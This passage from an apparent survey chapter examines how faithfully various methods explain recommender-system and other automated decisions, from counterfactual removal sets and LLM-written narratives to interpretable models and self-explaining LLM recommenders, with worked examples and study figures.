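Tran and colleagues then retrained two recommenders without the chosen films to check whether the predicted replacement came first. With five candidates, it did 57% of the time for one recommender and 82% for the other. The sets of removed films averaged 4.7 and 2.8 films, respectively. Choosing films only by their influence on the recommended item's score gave larger sets, averaging 9.1 and 4.9 films, and slightly lower success rates. They conclude that influence on the gap between the two items' scores matters more.

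The success rates matter to anyone putting the result into words, typically in a sentence such as "If you hadn't watched these films, we would have recommended *Donnie Brasco*." For the first recommender, 43% of such sentences would be wrong, and the user would have no reason to suspect it. A further comparison, *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022), warns that a repeated version of the search may produce smaller sets but more errors. Retraining the recommender without the chosen films before showing the sentence would catch these errors, but ACCENT was designed to avoid retraining.

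Tan and colleagues change the item instead of the history. Their method, CountER, looks for small reductions in how well the item does on aspects such as battery life. If Δ is the list of reductions, it minimises:

(sum of the squared reductions) + γ × (number of aspects changed)

subject to the item's new score being no higher than that of the first item outside the recommended list. The constant γ sets how strongly CountER prefers to change few aspects. A computer can't easily solve this problem directly, so CountER solves a smoother version and then checks that the item has left the list. When it could use several aspects, it succeeded for 86% to 100% of items, depending on the dataset. With one aspect, it succeeded for 63% to 95%, which means that for many items no single aspect it could find would account for the recommendation. CountER's output could tell a shopper that a phone is on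 the list because of its battery, but it gives the shopper nothing to delete.

A correct counterfactual explanation may be one of several. Suppose Ana had also watched a second Bond film with the same similarities as *Casino Royale*, and enough romantic comedies to keep the lead at 0.30. Deleting either Bond film would change the recommendation, so an explanation could name either. In *LLM-augmented counterfactual explanations*, Hasami (2025) argues that the choice should fit the user's tastes. Hasami found that ACCENT's sets did not reflect how strongly users generally preferred popular or obscure items, and used a language model to exclude out-of-character items from the history before the search. The resulting explanations matched users' habits better, with little increase in size or loss of accuracy.

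This seems a sensible way to choose between two equally valid sets, but it becomes risky if the excluded film was the main cause of the recommendation. For example, someone who usually watches obscure documentaries may be getting blockbusters because of one they watched years ago. An explanation that left out that film because it is untypical would hide the most useful thing the analysis found.

### Summarising a removal set

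Some removal sets are too long to show. In *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) studied a neural recommender trained on MovieLens ratings. They used seven methods to find films whose removal would push the top recommendation out of the user's top five. The average set size ranged from 10.4 films with ACCENT to 20.8 with a method that used SHAP. At most 7% of the successful sets had fewer than three films. Pushing a film out of the top five is harder than displacing it from first place, which may partly explain why these sets are larger than those of Tran and colleagues.

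A list of 15 films is accurate but hard to take in, so Cahlik and colleagues had language models summarise it. Each model received up to 20 films from the removal set and up to 20 from the rest of the history. The researchers gave it only each film's year and genre, because titles might have led it to draw on information about the films from its training. It then completed a sentence beginning "Because you watched".

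Two measures compare the resulting text *T* with the films:

Correctness = average match between *T* and the sampled films in the removal set

Informativeness = correctness − average match between *T* and the sampled films outside it

For Ana, the removal set is *Casino Royale* alone. "Because you watched spy films" has a correctness of 1. It also fits *Mission: Impossible*, one of her three other films, so its informativeness is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. "Because you watched films" is just as correct, but its informativeness is zero because it fits all three of the other films.

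Cahlik and colleagues then improved the language models through direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of explanations to train a model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Other language models judged which was better, based on correctness, informativeness and writing quality. For the final results, separate classifiers trained on human judgements scored the explanations. Their scores agreed with human judgements on 92% of test cases for matching films and 91% for writing.

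The table gives the lowest and highest averages across three language models, before and after this training. SPINRec, another method of finding removal sets, uses gradients and compares the user with realistic baseline users.

| Source of the removal set | Films removed | Correctness | Informativeness | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | 10.4 | 0.38–0.43, then 0.40–0.49 | 0.16–0.18, then 0.18–0.21 | 0.72–0.84, then 0.64–0.83 |
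| SPINRec | 12.3 | 0.36–0.41, then 0.43–0.50 | 0.15, then 0.15–0.22 | 0.71–0.85, then 0.64–0.71 |
| SHAP | 20.8 | 0.29–0.32, then 0.32–0.34 | 0.07–0.09, then 0.08–0.10 | 0.71–0.87, then 0.76–0.86 |

Training usually improved the first two measures but sometimes made the writing worse. The scores started low, though, and the best average informativeness in the study was 0.22, for a language model whose correctness was 0.50. Its explanations fitted half of the films whose removal mattered and 28% of the films whose removal was unnecessary.

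One published example is "(Because you watched) mystery and action films from 1970s to 1990s". It scored 1.00 for writing quality and 0.40 for correctness, which means it matched 40% of the sampled films in the removal set. It also matched 15% of the others, so its informativeness was 0.25. Another example, about comedies from the 1980s and 1990s, had an informativeness of −0.20 because it matched a larger share of the rest of the history than of the films it was supposed to summarise.

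Cahlik and colleagues conclude that such summaries keep their "causal grounding". The scores don't establish this, because the set of films removed in the test is not the set that the sentence describes. The recommender dropped the item when the original 10 or 20 films were removed. Nobody removed all the mystery and action films from the 1970s to the 1990s to see whether it would drop the item again. That test would be easy to run and would show whether a user who acted on the sentence would get a different recommendation.

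The recommender also learned from viewing records that did not include genres or years, so "mystery and action films" could mislead a user just as "because you like spy thrillers" would mislead Ana.

### Stories about loans and exam results

The same combination of analysis and language model can explain other automated decisions. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, call the results XAIstories. In one version, they give GPT-4 a description of the data, the prediction to be explained, and a table with each input's value and SHAP value. They prompt it to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that concentrates on the largest SHAP values and ends with a summary.

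Members of the public found the stories convincing in 93% of cases, and data scientists did in 78%. In another survey, 68 people answered questions about a model that assessed loan applicants, sometimes with a story and sometimes with a standard chart of SHAP values. When asked to pick the best one-sentence summary of the reasons for an assessment, 84% were right with a story and 34% with a chart. When asked to predict the effect of changing two inputs, 65% were right with a story and 49% with a chart.

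This is good evidence that many people can't read SHAP charts. The first comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the stories, because each story ended with a summary of the reasons that people were asked to identify. The stories didn't change how often people would have made the same lending decision as the model, which was 44% in both cases.

A published story about a refused loan misdescribes the applicant. The table lists the applicant's housing as "rent" and savings as under 100 Deutschmarks, but in the story the applicant lives "in their own house" and has "significant" savings. A refused applicant reading it could reasonably conclude that the bank had the wrong file. Martens and colleagues used the first story that GPT-4 produced, so a more careful procedure or a newer model might have avoided these mistakes.

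A subtler problem appears in a story about a student predicted to fail mathematics. GPT-4 wrote that the student's poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics". SHAP can show that the health entry moved the prediction, but not that illness harmed the student's concentration. Five of the data scientists objected to additions of this kind, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

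Martens and colleagues also tested stories explaining why photographs were misclassified, using the part of each picture that changed the classification when blurred. In one case, a classifier had labelled a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the label. Given this result, GPT-4 suggested that the cloud resembled the trail of a launch. Without it, GPT-4 attributed the error to the lighthouse's shape. People found stories based on the analysis at least as convincing as their own explanations 75% of the time, compared with 67% for stories written without it. Most of the appeal evidently came from the storytelling, so a story's being convincing is weak evidence that it was based on any analysis.

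Later work therefore checks the stories against the table. In *How good is my story?* (2024), a second language model extracts the claims a story makes about the inputs so that a program can compare them with the SHAP results. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) checks each input's rank, sign and value and sends any corrections back to the model writing the story. This could catch the error about the applicant's house, but it would not settle whether poor health affects concentration, because the table contains nothing to compare that claim with. Such checks are still needed, since *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) built a system for explaining credit risk as the literature recommends and found that it failed a minimal test of faithfulness.

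*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that uses a language model to interpret the question and fixed templates, rather than free-form writing, to answer it. If a doctor asks how important body mass index is for patients over 30, the language model translates this into two operations, one that selects those patients and one that ranks the inputs by importance. Other software carries out the operations and puts the results into a template. The system also compares several attribution methods by altering the inputs each one ranks highest, and uses the method whose top inputs affect the prediction most.

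With TalkToModel, 45 healthcare workers correctly answered 92% of the questions they completed, compared with 66% using a conventional dashboard. Templates prevent the system from inventing reasons, but it can still mistranslate a question and answer the wrong one. The best language model translated 64% to 77% of the questions exactly right across three test sets. A mistranslation may be easier to notice than an invented reason, because the answer states which group and input it covers.

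### Many small causes in one sentence

Checking signs and values can ensure that each statement in an explanation agrees with the analysis, but not that a few statements represent the whole analysis. Suppose 300 films in someone's history contribute equally to a recommendation. An explanation that names three of them is accurate about each, but it covers only 1% of the total contribution and suggests that those three mattered more than the rest.

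This loss can be measured. *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports that its text mentions an average of 94% of the total SHAP contribution. Sani and colleagues limit FIRE to five features but don't report a comparable figure, so a reader can't tell whether those features account for most of a prediction or a small part of it. Coverage also depends on which output is analysed. Naming *Casino Royale* and *Mission: Impossible* covers 80% of the score of *The Bourne Identity*, but 64% of its lead over *Midnight in Paris* (0.70 of 1.10, the sum of the four contributions' absolute values). The films left out of the explanation of that lead all counted against the recommendation.

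Replacing the films with a category raises coverage but includes films that played no part, as the summaries of removal sets did. It also hides how the causes combine. If the recommender drops an item only after 15 films are removed, each film may be unimportant on its own. A user who reads "Because you watched action films" can't tell whether deleting one of them would be enough to change the recommendation.

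A more faithful sentence would be "No single film decided this, but removing these 15 would change it", with a link to the list. This is less appealing than a story about the user's tastes, and few people would want to delete 15 films to get rid of one suggestion. But users would learn from it that deleting one or two probably won't help. To make explanations both short and complete, a designer may have to change the recommender so that each recommendation has fewer causes.

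## Building recommenders whose evidence can be read directly

In the fourth approach, engineers build the recommender itself to calculate with quantities people can understand, such as the films someone has watched or the quality of a phone's battery. The explanation reports those same quantities. Ana's recommender already works this way.

The argument for this approach is that an analysis of an opaque model can be wrong, as ACCENT's often was. If a recommender only adds up readable parts, its explanations don't have to be estimated. The main worry is that it will be less accurate, because using only readable quantities gives it less freedom to fit the data.

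### Explicit factor models

Zhang, Lai and colleagues set the pattern in *Explicit Factor Models for Explainable Recommendation* (2014), which gives names to some of the factors in a latent factor model. Their program searches reviews for product features and opinions about them, so "the battery is excellent" counts as a positive mention of the battery. It then fills in two tables, here on a scale from 1 to 5:

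Interest of a user in a feature = 1 + 4 × [2 / (1 + e^(−*t*)) − 1]

Quality of an item on a feature = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *t* is how often the user has mentioned the feature, and *s* is the number of positive mentions of the item's feature minus the number of negative ones. Someone who has mentioned batteries once gets an interest score of 2.85, and someone who has mentioned them three times gets 4.62. A phone whose battery has three more positive mentions than negative ones gets a quality score of 4.81.

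Most people mention only a few features, so the model estimates the missing entries by factorising both tables together with the ratings. The final score has two parts:

Score = α × (average of interest × quality, rescaled, over the features the user cares about most) + (1 − α) × predicted rating

The explanation is a template saying that the user might be interested in a certain feature, on which the product performs well. Only the feature's name varies, so little of the text can be made up.

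The first part of the score is readable, but the predicted rating also depends on ordinary latent factors, which Zhang, Lai and colleagues kept for accuracy. A phone could therefore rank first mainly because of factors nobody can name, while the templated explanation gives its battery as the reason. The best-matching feature may also not distinguish the phone from its competitors, like the screen in Tan and colleagues' example. A designer could reduce the first problem by raising α, though this would probably reduce accuracy. Fixing the second would require a sentence that compares the phone with the runner-up.

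### Recommending by following a path

A path through a knowledge graph is another kind of readable evidence. G-Refer and PURE look for paths after a recommender has chosen the item. Xian, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Explainable Recommendation*, made the search for paths part of the choice. Their system, PGPR, starts at the user and takes up to three steps along the graph's links. If it ends at an item, that item becomes a candidate. One path for Ana might be:

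Ana → watched → *Casino Royale* → has theme → espionage → is a theme of → *The Bourne Identity*

PGPR learns which steps to take by trial and error. A path that ends at an item earns a reward, which is larger when the item seems to suit the user better, and any other path earns nothing. When making recommendations, PGPR explores many promising paths and keeps the most probable one to each item as the explanation for that item. In 2026, researchers put such paths into words for an experiment on whether people can tell true explanations from invented ones.

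The path accurately shows how PGPR reached the film, but it doesn't determine the film's rank. PGPR ranks the candidates by the same score it used as a reward, which it calculates from learned lists of numbers for the user and the item. The score doesn't depend on the path, so *The Bourne Identity* would have kept its place if PGPR had reached it through another viewer who had watched both films. An explanation that said "We found this through *Casino Royale*" would therefore be faithful to PGPR, but one that said "this ranked first because of its espionage theme" would not.

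### MG-GAT: neighbours and their features

MG-GAT (multi-graph attention network) exposes evidence inside a neural network and passes it to a language model. *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention* (Leng, Liu and Ruiz, 2026) uses MG-GAT to predict ratings on Yelp. The model draws on past ratings, the attributes of users and businesses, friendships between users, and links between businesses that are close together, share customers or belong to the same category.

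MG-GAT represents each restaurant partly by a weighted average of its neighbours in this network. The weights, called neighbour importance, are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. A second set of numbers, called feature relevance, connects each weight to attributes such as bike parking. For a restaurant and one of its neighbours, the network first calculates:

Raw score = *a* · (restaurant's attributes) + *b* · (neighbour's attributes)

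Here *a* and *b* are the feature relevance coefficients, one for each attribute. After shrinking any negative raw scores, the network turns them into weights:

Neighbour's importance = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all neighbours)

Suppose a restaurant has two neighbours, and *b* gives 1.0 for chicken wings and 0.4 for bike parking. The neighbour with both gets 1.4, and the other, with only bike parking, gets 0.4. Their weights are 73% and 27%, and the whole difference comes from the wings. An ordinary attention network calculates with numbers that have no named meaning, so nobody could trace the difference this way.

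The explanation stage starts with the most important neighbouring restaurants that the user has rated highly. It ranks features by how much they contribute to those neighbours' raw scores and passes only the top neighbours and features to a language model. The model drafts several plans and explanations, each with a line listing the evidence used, and the system rejects any draft that cites a restaurant or feature outside the selection. The model then grades the remaining drafts while playing a fan of each neighbouring restaurant, and grades from fans of more important neighbours count more.

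This ties the text to the calculation much more closely than asking a language model for a reason does, but the two can still differ. In the example, the recommended restaurant's own attributes add the same amount to both raw scores. As long as the scores stay positive, the weights remain 73% and 27% whether or not the restaurant serves wings. The formula has no term for features that two restaurants have in common. Yet a published explanation recommends Fanzone Wings & Ribs because it "shares these features" with two restaurants the reader loved. Shared features may be a good reason to go, but the network did not use them to weight the neighbours.

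MG-GAT's explanations can also lose the sign of a feature's contribution, as FIRE's may. MG-GAT ranks features by the absolute size of their contributions, so it can select one that made a neighbour less important. The neighbour weights are the same for every user, and a large weight doesn't show whether the neighbour raised or lowered the predicted rating. The explanations also omit the steps after MG-GAT averages the neighbours, in which it applies further layers, adds a learned list of numbers for each user and restaurant, and multiplies the two resulting lists as an ordinary latent factor model does.

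The table gives the typical error in predicted ratings, in stars, with large errors counting for more.

| Recommender | Ontario | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| MG-GAT, readable version | 1.210 | 1.249 |
| MG-GAT, less readable version | 1.130 | 1.217 |
| DGAN, the most accurate rival | 1.203 | 1.250 |
| KGAT, a rival with some readable evidence | 1.383 | 1.450 |

The less readable version allows a more complicated relationship between attributes and neighbour weights, and its error is lower by 0.080 stars in Ontario and 0.032 in Pennsylvania. Leng and colleagues consider this a modest loss of accuracy in exchange for readability. *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded LLM Explanations with Multigraph Attention*, published in *Information Systems Research*, states in its abstract that MG-GAT has the lowest error in both regions. But in the working paper's figures, the readable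 version beats DGAN only in Pennsylvania, by 0.001 stars.

Leng and colleagues also tested the explanations on 1,363 people, who each judged a restaurant recommendation on behalf of their closest friend. With MG-GAT's explanation, participants gave an average of 5.82 out of 7 for how well the restaurant matched the friend's interests, and 5.24 for whether the friend would try the platform's other recommendations. Both scores were significantly higher than with no explanation, a list of similar restaurants, an explanation about friends' tastes, or one based on SHAP. People also rated MG-GAT's explanation higher than the SHAP version for trust, persuasiveness and satisfaction, but ratings for transparency, effectiveness and efficiency did not differ significantly.

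The experiment's materials, reproduced in the article's online appendix, probably favoured MG-GAT. Before seeing the Fanzone recommendation, participants read that the friend had liked two restaurants with chicken wings, bike parking and a casual atmosphere, suitable for lunch or dinner. MG-GAT's explanation mentioned all of these features. The SHAP explanation mentioned takeout, free WiFi, a lively bar and other features, most of which weren't in the description. Leng and colleagues also calculated the SHAP values from a separate model that used only attributes, so the SHAP text didn't explain MG-GAT. The results show that participants found MG-GAT's explanation appealing, but not that they valued its connection to the recommender.

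### Attention weights and causes

Neighbour importance is an attention weight, the share a neural network gives to one of several inputs when it averages them. Researchers disagree about whether such weights explain a model's output. In *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace took trained text classifiers and often found different attention weights that produced nearly the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith removed inputs in order of attention and found that the order was only a rough guide to which inputs the decision depended on.

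The same could happen in MG-GAT. If two neighbours have almost identical lists of numbers, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the average. A neighbour with a weight of 73% could then fail the deletion test for a necessary factor, because the other neighbour would supply nearly the same numbers in its place.

Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each case, without showing that a trained model would produce the alternatives. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to use different weights, those weights were less useful than the originals in a further test. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. This is a fair reply if an explanation only has to show one way the model combined its inputs, but it is less helpful to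 a user who wants to know what would change the recommendation.

Leng and colleagues accept this limit and present the weights as evidence the model used, not as causes. When they removed neighbour importance from the model, its error in Ontario rose from 1.210 to 1.257 stars, so the weights improve predictions on average. To show that one neighbour affected one recommendation, they would need to remove that neighbour and predict the rating again.

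### Viewer types with readable ratings

Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, avoided attention and restricted a latent factor model instead. An ordinary model can use any numbers for its factors, including negative ones. In this version, each factor is a type of viewer, and the number for a film is the rating that type would give it, from 1 to 5. Each user is a mixture of types, with shares that add up to 1:

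Predicted rating = sum over types of (user's share of the type × the type's rating of the film)

Suppose Ana is 60% one type of viewer, 30% a second and 10% a third, and these types would give *The Bourne Identity* 4.8, 4.0 and 3.0 stars. Her predicted rating is the weighted average, (0.6 × 4.8) + (0.3 × 4.0) + (0.1 × 3.0) = 4.38. A reader can check every step without knowing how the model learned the types.

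Manderlier and colleagues trained the model on about 3.9 million ratings of 100 films. It predicted slightly better when there were fewer types to read. Its typical error on new ratings was 0.83 stars with three types, 0.85 with five and 0.89 with ten. They chose five to get a wider range of distinct types. They report no unrestricted model on the same data, so the restrictions' effect on accuracy is unknown.

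A language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, then described each type from its ratings and the films' genres. It named one type "The Epic Enthusiast", who favours films such as *Saving Private Ryan* and *Braveheart*, and another "The Dark Explorer", who favours *Joker* and *Pulp Fiction*. These names make the types easier to discuss, but they are guesses, since the recommender learned the types from ratings alone.

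In the user study, 326 students and staff at the University of Mons in Belgium each judged three recommendations. One group got no explanation. The other three groups got explanations that the language model based on the viewer types, on films the person had rated highly, or on both.

People rated the explanations based on past films as slightly more transparent than those based on the model. Manderlier and colleagues point out that the recommender doesn't directly use a list of liked films, so people found the less faithful explanations more transparent. The combined version scored lower than either of the others on satisfaction and on helping people make an informed decision. The explanations had no significant effect on how people rated the films.

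This doesn't show that people dislike reading about the mechanism, because the explanations they read hardly described it. The prompt told the language model to explain the film "without mentioning matrix factorization or user type weightings" and to avoid linking it to a single user type. One explanation praised *Jurassic Park* for its epic action and its reflections on human ambition, without mentioning user types. Many participants found such texts vague and thought they could apply to any film or user. A fairer test would use a sentence such as "You rate films most like viewers who love *Terminator* and *Gone Girl*, and we expect them to give this 4.8 stars".

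The explanations were also incomplete because they did not mention that the system chose films partly at random. To add variety, it drew three films from up to 20 with predicted ratings of at least 4, favouring higher ratings. This raised the number of different films recommended from 56 to 95, but it meant that a film could appear ahead of one with a higher predicted rating.

### Profiles that users can edit

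Users could test an explanation themselves if the recommender worked from a description they could edit. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan built such a system in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (2019). The system represents a person's tastes as combinations of tags, which it uses both to rank films and to write simple sentences like "You like spy films, especially funny ones". In a conventional test without user edits, it performed about as well as standard collaborative filtering. It has an advantage when tastes change, because correcting one sentence takes less effort than changing the ratings of many films.

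Radlinski, Balog and colleagues went further in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022), arguing that future recommenders could use a profile in ordinary prose instead of an unreadable list of numbers. People could then inspect and correct the profile, or take it to another service. The paper proposed a direction for research and did not present a finished system.

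Users can run the deletion test themselves if they can edit their profiles. If Ana's profile reads "enjoys spy films and stories set in Paris", she can delete "spy films" and see whether *The Bourne Identity* drops in her recommendations. If it doesn't, that part of the profile wasn't necessary for the recommendation. If no edit ever changes any recommendation, the recommender isn't using the profile.

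But a person who can read the input still can't see how the recommender uses it. A language model that ranks films from Ana's profile might rank them differently if the profile said "enjoys spy films" instead of "likes films about spies", and she couldn't tell why from the wording. If the service also uses her viewing history, even an accurate profile describes only part of the evidence, and deleting a line from it might have little effect.

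### What Facebook's "Your Algorithm" reveals

Meta brought a control of this kind, "Your Algorithm", to Facebook on 13 October 2026, after introducing it on Instagram. Users can see the topics that Facebook has inferred from their activity, and add or remove them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). They can also write what they want to see more or less of. Language models interpret these requests, and Meta promises that recommendations will adapt within the same session (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*).

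The list shows users some of what Facebook has concluded about them, which is more than most feeds reveal. If someone adds cycling and soon sees many more posts about bicycles, that is some evidence the request had an effect. But the list doesn't explain why a particular post appeared. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta combines the instructions with its existing signals, so a cycling post could appear because of the listed interest, a video the user watched yesterday, or both.

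Removing a topic is a weak test for the same reason. If posts about it keep coming, the user can't tell whether Facebook ignored the request or other signals outweighed it. If they stop, there may just be fewer of them to show. Meta could compare the feed with and without the topic while holding everything else fixed, but users can't.

An instruction's effect may also fade. Hutchinson reports that Meta gives newly added interests extra weight only for a limited period. A similar control on Threads, Meta's text-based app, lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. Trattner argues that an explicit removal should last for a stated time unless the user changes it, and that auditors should check whether excluded topics return early. Such checks would show whether the control works as stated, but not what caused any single recommendation.

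### Chains of models and mistakes in the wording

Facebook, like YouTube, chooses what to recommend in stages, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Making one model readable would therefore leave the other stages unexplained. If an earlier stage had discarded *Midnight in Paris*, the readable final stage would accurately show how it compared *The Bourne Identity* with another film, but that film would not be the real runner-up.

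The service could limit its claim, for example by telling Ana that the recommended film scored highest among the 500 the system compared. Engineers could also make the earlier stages readable, as YouTube Music's old templates did for one stage. Or they could delete *Casino Royale* from Ana's history and rerun every stage. If her recommendation changes, *Casino Royale* was necessary for the service's choice, however many models took part.

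The wording can still contain mistakes too. Leng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain recommendations for 102 restaurants, and three people checked the results. With a basic prompt, 24.24% of the explanations contained at least one statement that the supplied facts contradicted or didn't support. A typical mistake was to credit one restaurant with another's outdoor seating. MG-GAT's procedure reduced the rate to 9.8%. The procedure's evidence line lists the restaurants and features separately, so a draft can pass the check while attaching a permitted feature to the wrong restaurant.

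The simplest remedy is to do without the language model. MG-GAT has a mode that puts the selected neighbours and features into fixed templates. The template text scored 2.39 for coherence on an automatic test, compared with 4.33 for the language model's text. Some designers may prefer the smoother text for restaurant recommendations and accept its errors. But if Ana uses an explanation to decide which films to delete from her history, a clumsy sentence that names the right film will be more useful to her.

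## Letting the language model that recommends give its own reasons

An explanation written by a separate language model can describe the recommender inaccurately. In the fifth approach, the language model that makes the recommendation also writes the reason for it, called a self-explanation.

This approach suits a growing class of recommenders, in which a language model reads the user's history and generates the next item itself. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes such systems and lists readable justifications among their benefits. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) calls the reasoning they write "a transparency mechanism".

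There are good reasons to expect this to work. A model that has just chosen *The Bourne Identity* for Ana may have information about what led to that choice that an outside observer lacks. If it read her history as text, it can name the films without translating from numbers. Ana could also ask a follow-up question, such as whether it would still recommend the film if she hadn't watched *Casino Royale*, although the answer would be another self-explanation and could also be wrong.

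The danger is that the model chooses a film first and produces a reason afterwards. Once the film's title is in the text, the model only has to continue that text plausibly, and it could do the same for another film, such as *Midnight in Paris*. Some researchers therefore have the model write the reason before it names a film.

### Writing the reason before the recommendation

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration*, describe a system of this kind at SK Telecom, a South Korean telecoms company:

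1. They took customers' histories from Amazon review data, along with the item each customer chose next.
2. GPT-4o received the history and the next item, and wrote a reason why the item followed from the history. It also flagged cases where no coherent reason existed, and the team removed those.
3. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3, to read a history, write the reason and then name the item.

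A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on everything before it. The probability of a reason followed by an item is therefore:

P(reason, item | history) = P(reason | history) × P(item | history, reason)

The last factor is conditioned on the reason, so the reason can affect the choice. If the model generated the item first, the last factor would be P(reason | history, item), and the reason could not affect which item it chose.

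But the last factor also contains the history, and the model may rely on the history alone. Suppose Ana's recommender writes "Ana enjoys spy films" and then gives *The Bourne Identity* a probability of 70%. If researchers replaced that sentence with "Ana enjoys films set in Paris" and the probability stayed at 70%, the reason would have made no difference, even though it came first. If the probability fell to 20%, the reason would have mattered.

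Instead of running this test, Park and colleagues compared their model with a version that had the same training but named the item without writing a reason. The version that wrote reasons ranked the right item first more often. They also graded the reasons with ChatGPT, which gave 76% of them the top score. In an eight-week live test, customers clicked on the model's recommendations 1.48 times as often as on recommendations picked by people, and 1.61 times as often as on those from a conventional system. Neither alternative came with explanations, so the test doesn't show whether customers clicked more because of the reasons or because the items were better.

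The training data raises a further doubt, because GPT-4o had the answer when it wrote each reason, while the trained model has to write its reason without it. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Rationales*, warn that this method may teach a model to justify a prediction it has already made. Using data on videos, advertisements and products, they compared reasons from a teacher model that had seen the next item with reasons from one that had seen only the history. The informed teacher's reasons made the correct item easier to predict, but the recommender trained on them wrote reasons that made it harder to predict.

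Ye and colleagues also scored each reason by how much it helped their recommender predict the correct item. The average correlation between these scores and three measures of the text, including a language model's grade, was only 0.07. A high grade, like those ChatGPT gave most of Park and colleagues' reasons, is therefore poor evidence that a reason contributed to the recommendation.

### Does the choice depend on the reason?

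In *Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation*, He, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave a trained recommender ideal reasons, written with knowledge of the correct item. The recommender then ranked the correct item in its top five in 11.7% of cases. When they deleted the item's category from the reasons, the figure fell to 5.4%. The content of the reasons clearly affected the choice, although the deleted words had given away part of the answer.

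He and colleagues also found reason to think this influence is limited. Many of these recommenders represent items by short codes that did not appear in the ordinary text the language model learned from. During training, the model's internal representations of the codes and of ordinary words drifted apart. Their mathematical analysis suggests that when these representations are only weakly connected, a written reason can have only a slight effect on which code the model chooses.

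They then replaced the reasons with a few meaningless "pause" symbols, which give the network extra steps of calculation before it names an item. This improved accuracy by up to 6.22% over standard methods, including ones that write reasons. Writing a reason first also gives the model extra steps, so some of the gain in accuracy in Park and colleagues' comparison could have come from those steps and not from what the reasons said.

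In *Verifiable Reasoning for LLM-based Generative Recommendation* (Lin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the intermediate reasoning consists entirely of lists of numbers, so there are no words to show a user. The paper points out that the usual training rewards only the recommended item and does not directly reward or penalize the reasoning.

A stricter design hides most of the history from the model when it makes its choice. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales*, have a language model read a customer's history and write a few claims, such as "prefers comfort", each citing past purchases. The same model then recommends an item from only the claims and the purchases they cite. To measure whether a claim matters, they delete it and leave the cited purchases in place:

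Influence of a claim = target's lead with the claim − target's lead without it

The target is the item the customer chose next, and its lead is measured against the strongest of several other items. Deleting a claim with no real effect would change the lead at random, reducing it about half the time.

| Data | Deletions that reduced the lead, ordinary training | Deletions that reduced the lead, training that rewards influence |
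|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 53.2% | 82.1% |
| Tools | 52.7% | 80.3% |
| Yelp | 51.8% | 72.6% |

With ordinary training, the claims had almost no influence on the recommendations, even though they came first and the model had little other input. Some may have repeated what the cited purchases already showed. Training that penalised claims without influence made the claims much more influential and the recommendations slightly more accurate.

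Even the better figures don't show that the claims explain what customers saw. The target reached the top ten recommendations for only 4% to 7% of customers, so most of these tests were about an item the system would not have shown. Repeating the deletions for the top-ranked item would test an explanation more directly.

### Training a language model to imitate a recommender

A company may want to keep its existing recommender and still get explanations of this kind. In *RecExplainer*, Lei, Lian and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to imitate a separate recommender, hoping it could then explain that recommender's recommendations as if they were its own. They used Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate SASRec, a neural network that predicts the next item from the order of past ones.

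Vicuna learned to predict SASRec's top recommendation, put five items in SASRec's order, and judge whether SASRec would score an item high or low. It also practised describing items, and trained on general conversations so that it wouldn't lose its other abilities. Lei and colleagues tried three ways of presenting the user:

| Version | What the language model receives |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Titles of the items in the user's history |
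| Intention | SASRec's list of numbers for the user |
| Hybrid | Both |

The hybrid version agreed with SASRec's high or low score in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, while untrained Vicuna did no better than guessing. The intention version imitated SASRec at least as well on this task, but its explanations were the worst of the three because it invented purchases. SASRec's numbers evidently held enough information to predict its choices but not enough to recover the user's history, so a model that imitates a recommender well may not even give factually correct explanations.

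It doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either, because none of the training tasks rewards Vicuna for giving SASRec's reasons. If spy films are mostly the same films that have similar audiences, a model that goes by genre could match Ana's recommender almost perfectly. It would then explain the recommendation of *The Bourne Identity* by the film's genre rather than its audience.

In one published case, the stated reason did not support the decision. SASRec did not recommend *Far Cry 2*, an Xbox 360 game, to one user. The hybrid version did not recommend it either, and its explanation was that the platform was unsuitable because the user preferred "Xbox and Nintendo gaming platforms".

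Lei and colleagues checked the explanations against SASRec's output by training another model to estimate SASRec's score for an item from the explanation alone. On video games, its average squared error was 1.28 with the hybrid version's explanations and 3.48 with ChatGPT's. This shows that the explanations carried information about SASRec, but the published examples open by predicting whether the user will like the item, and that prediction would improve the estimate even if every reason after it were invented. A better test would measure what the explanation reveals about cases it doesn't mention.

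### Predicting what the model will do next

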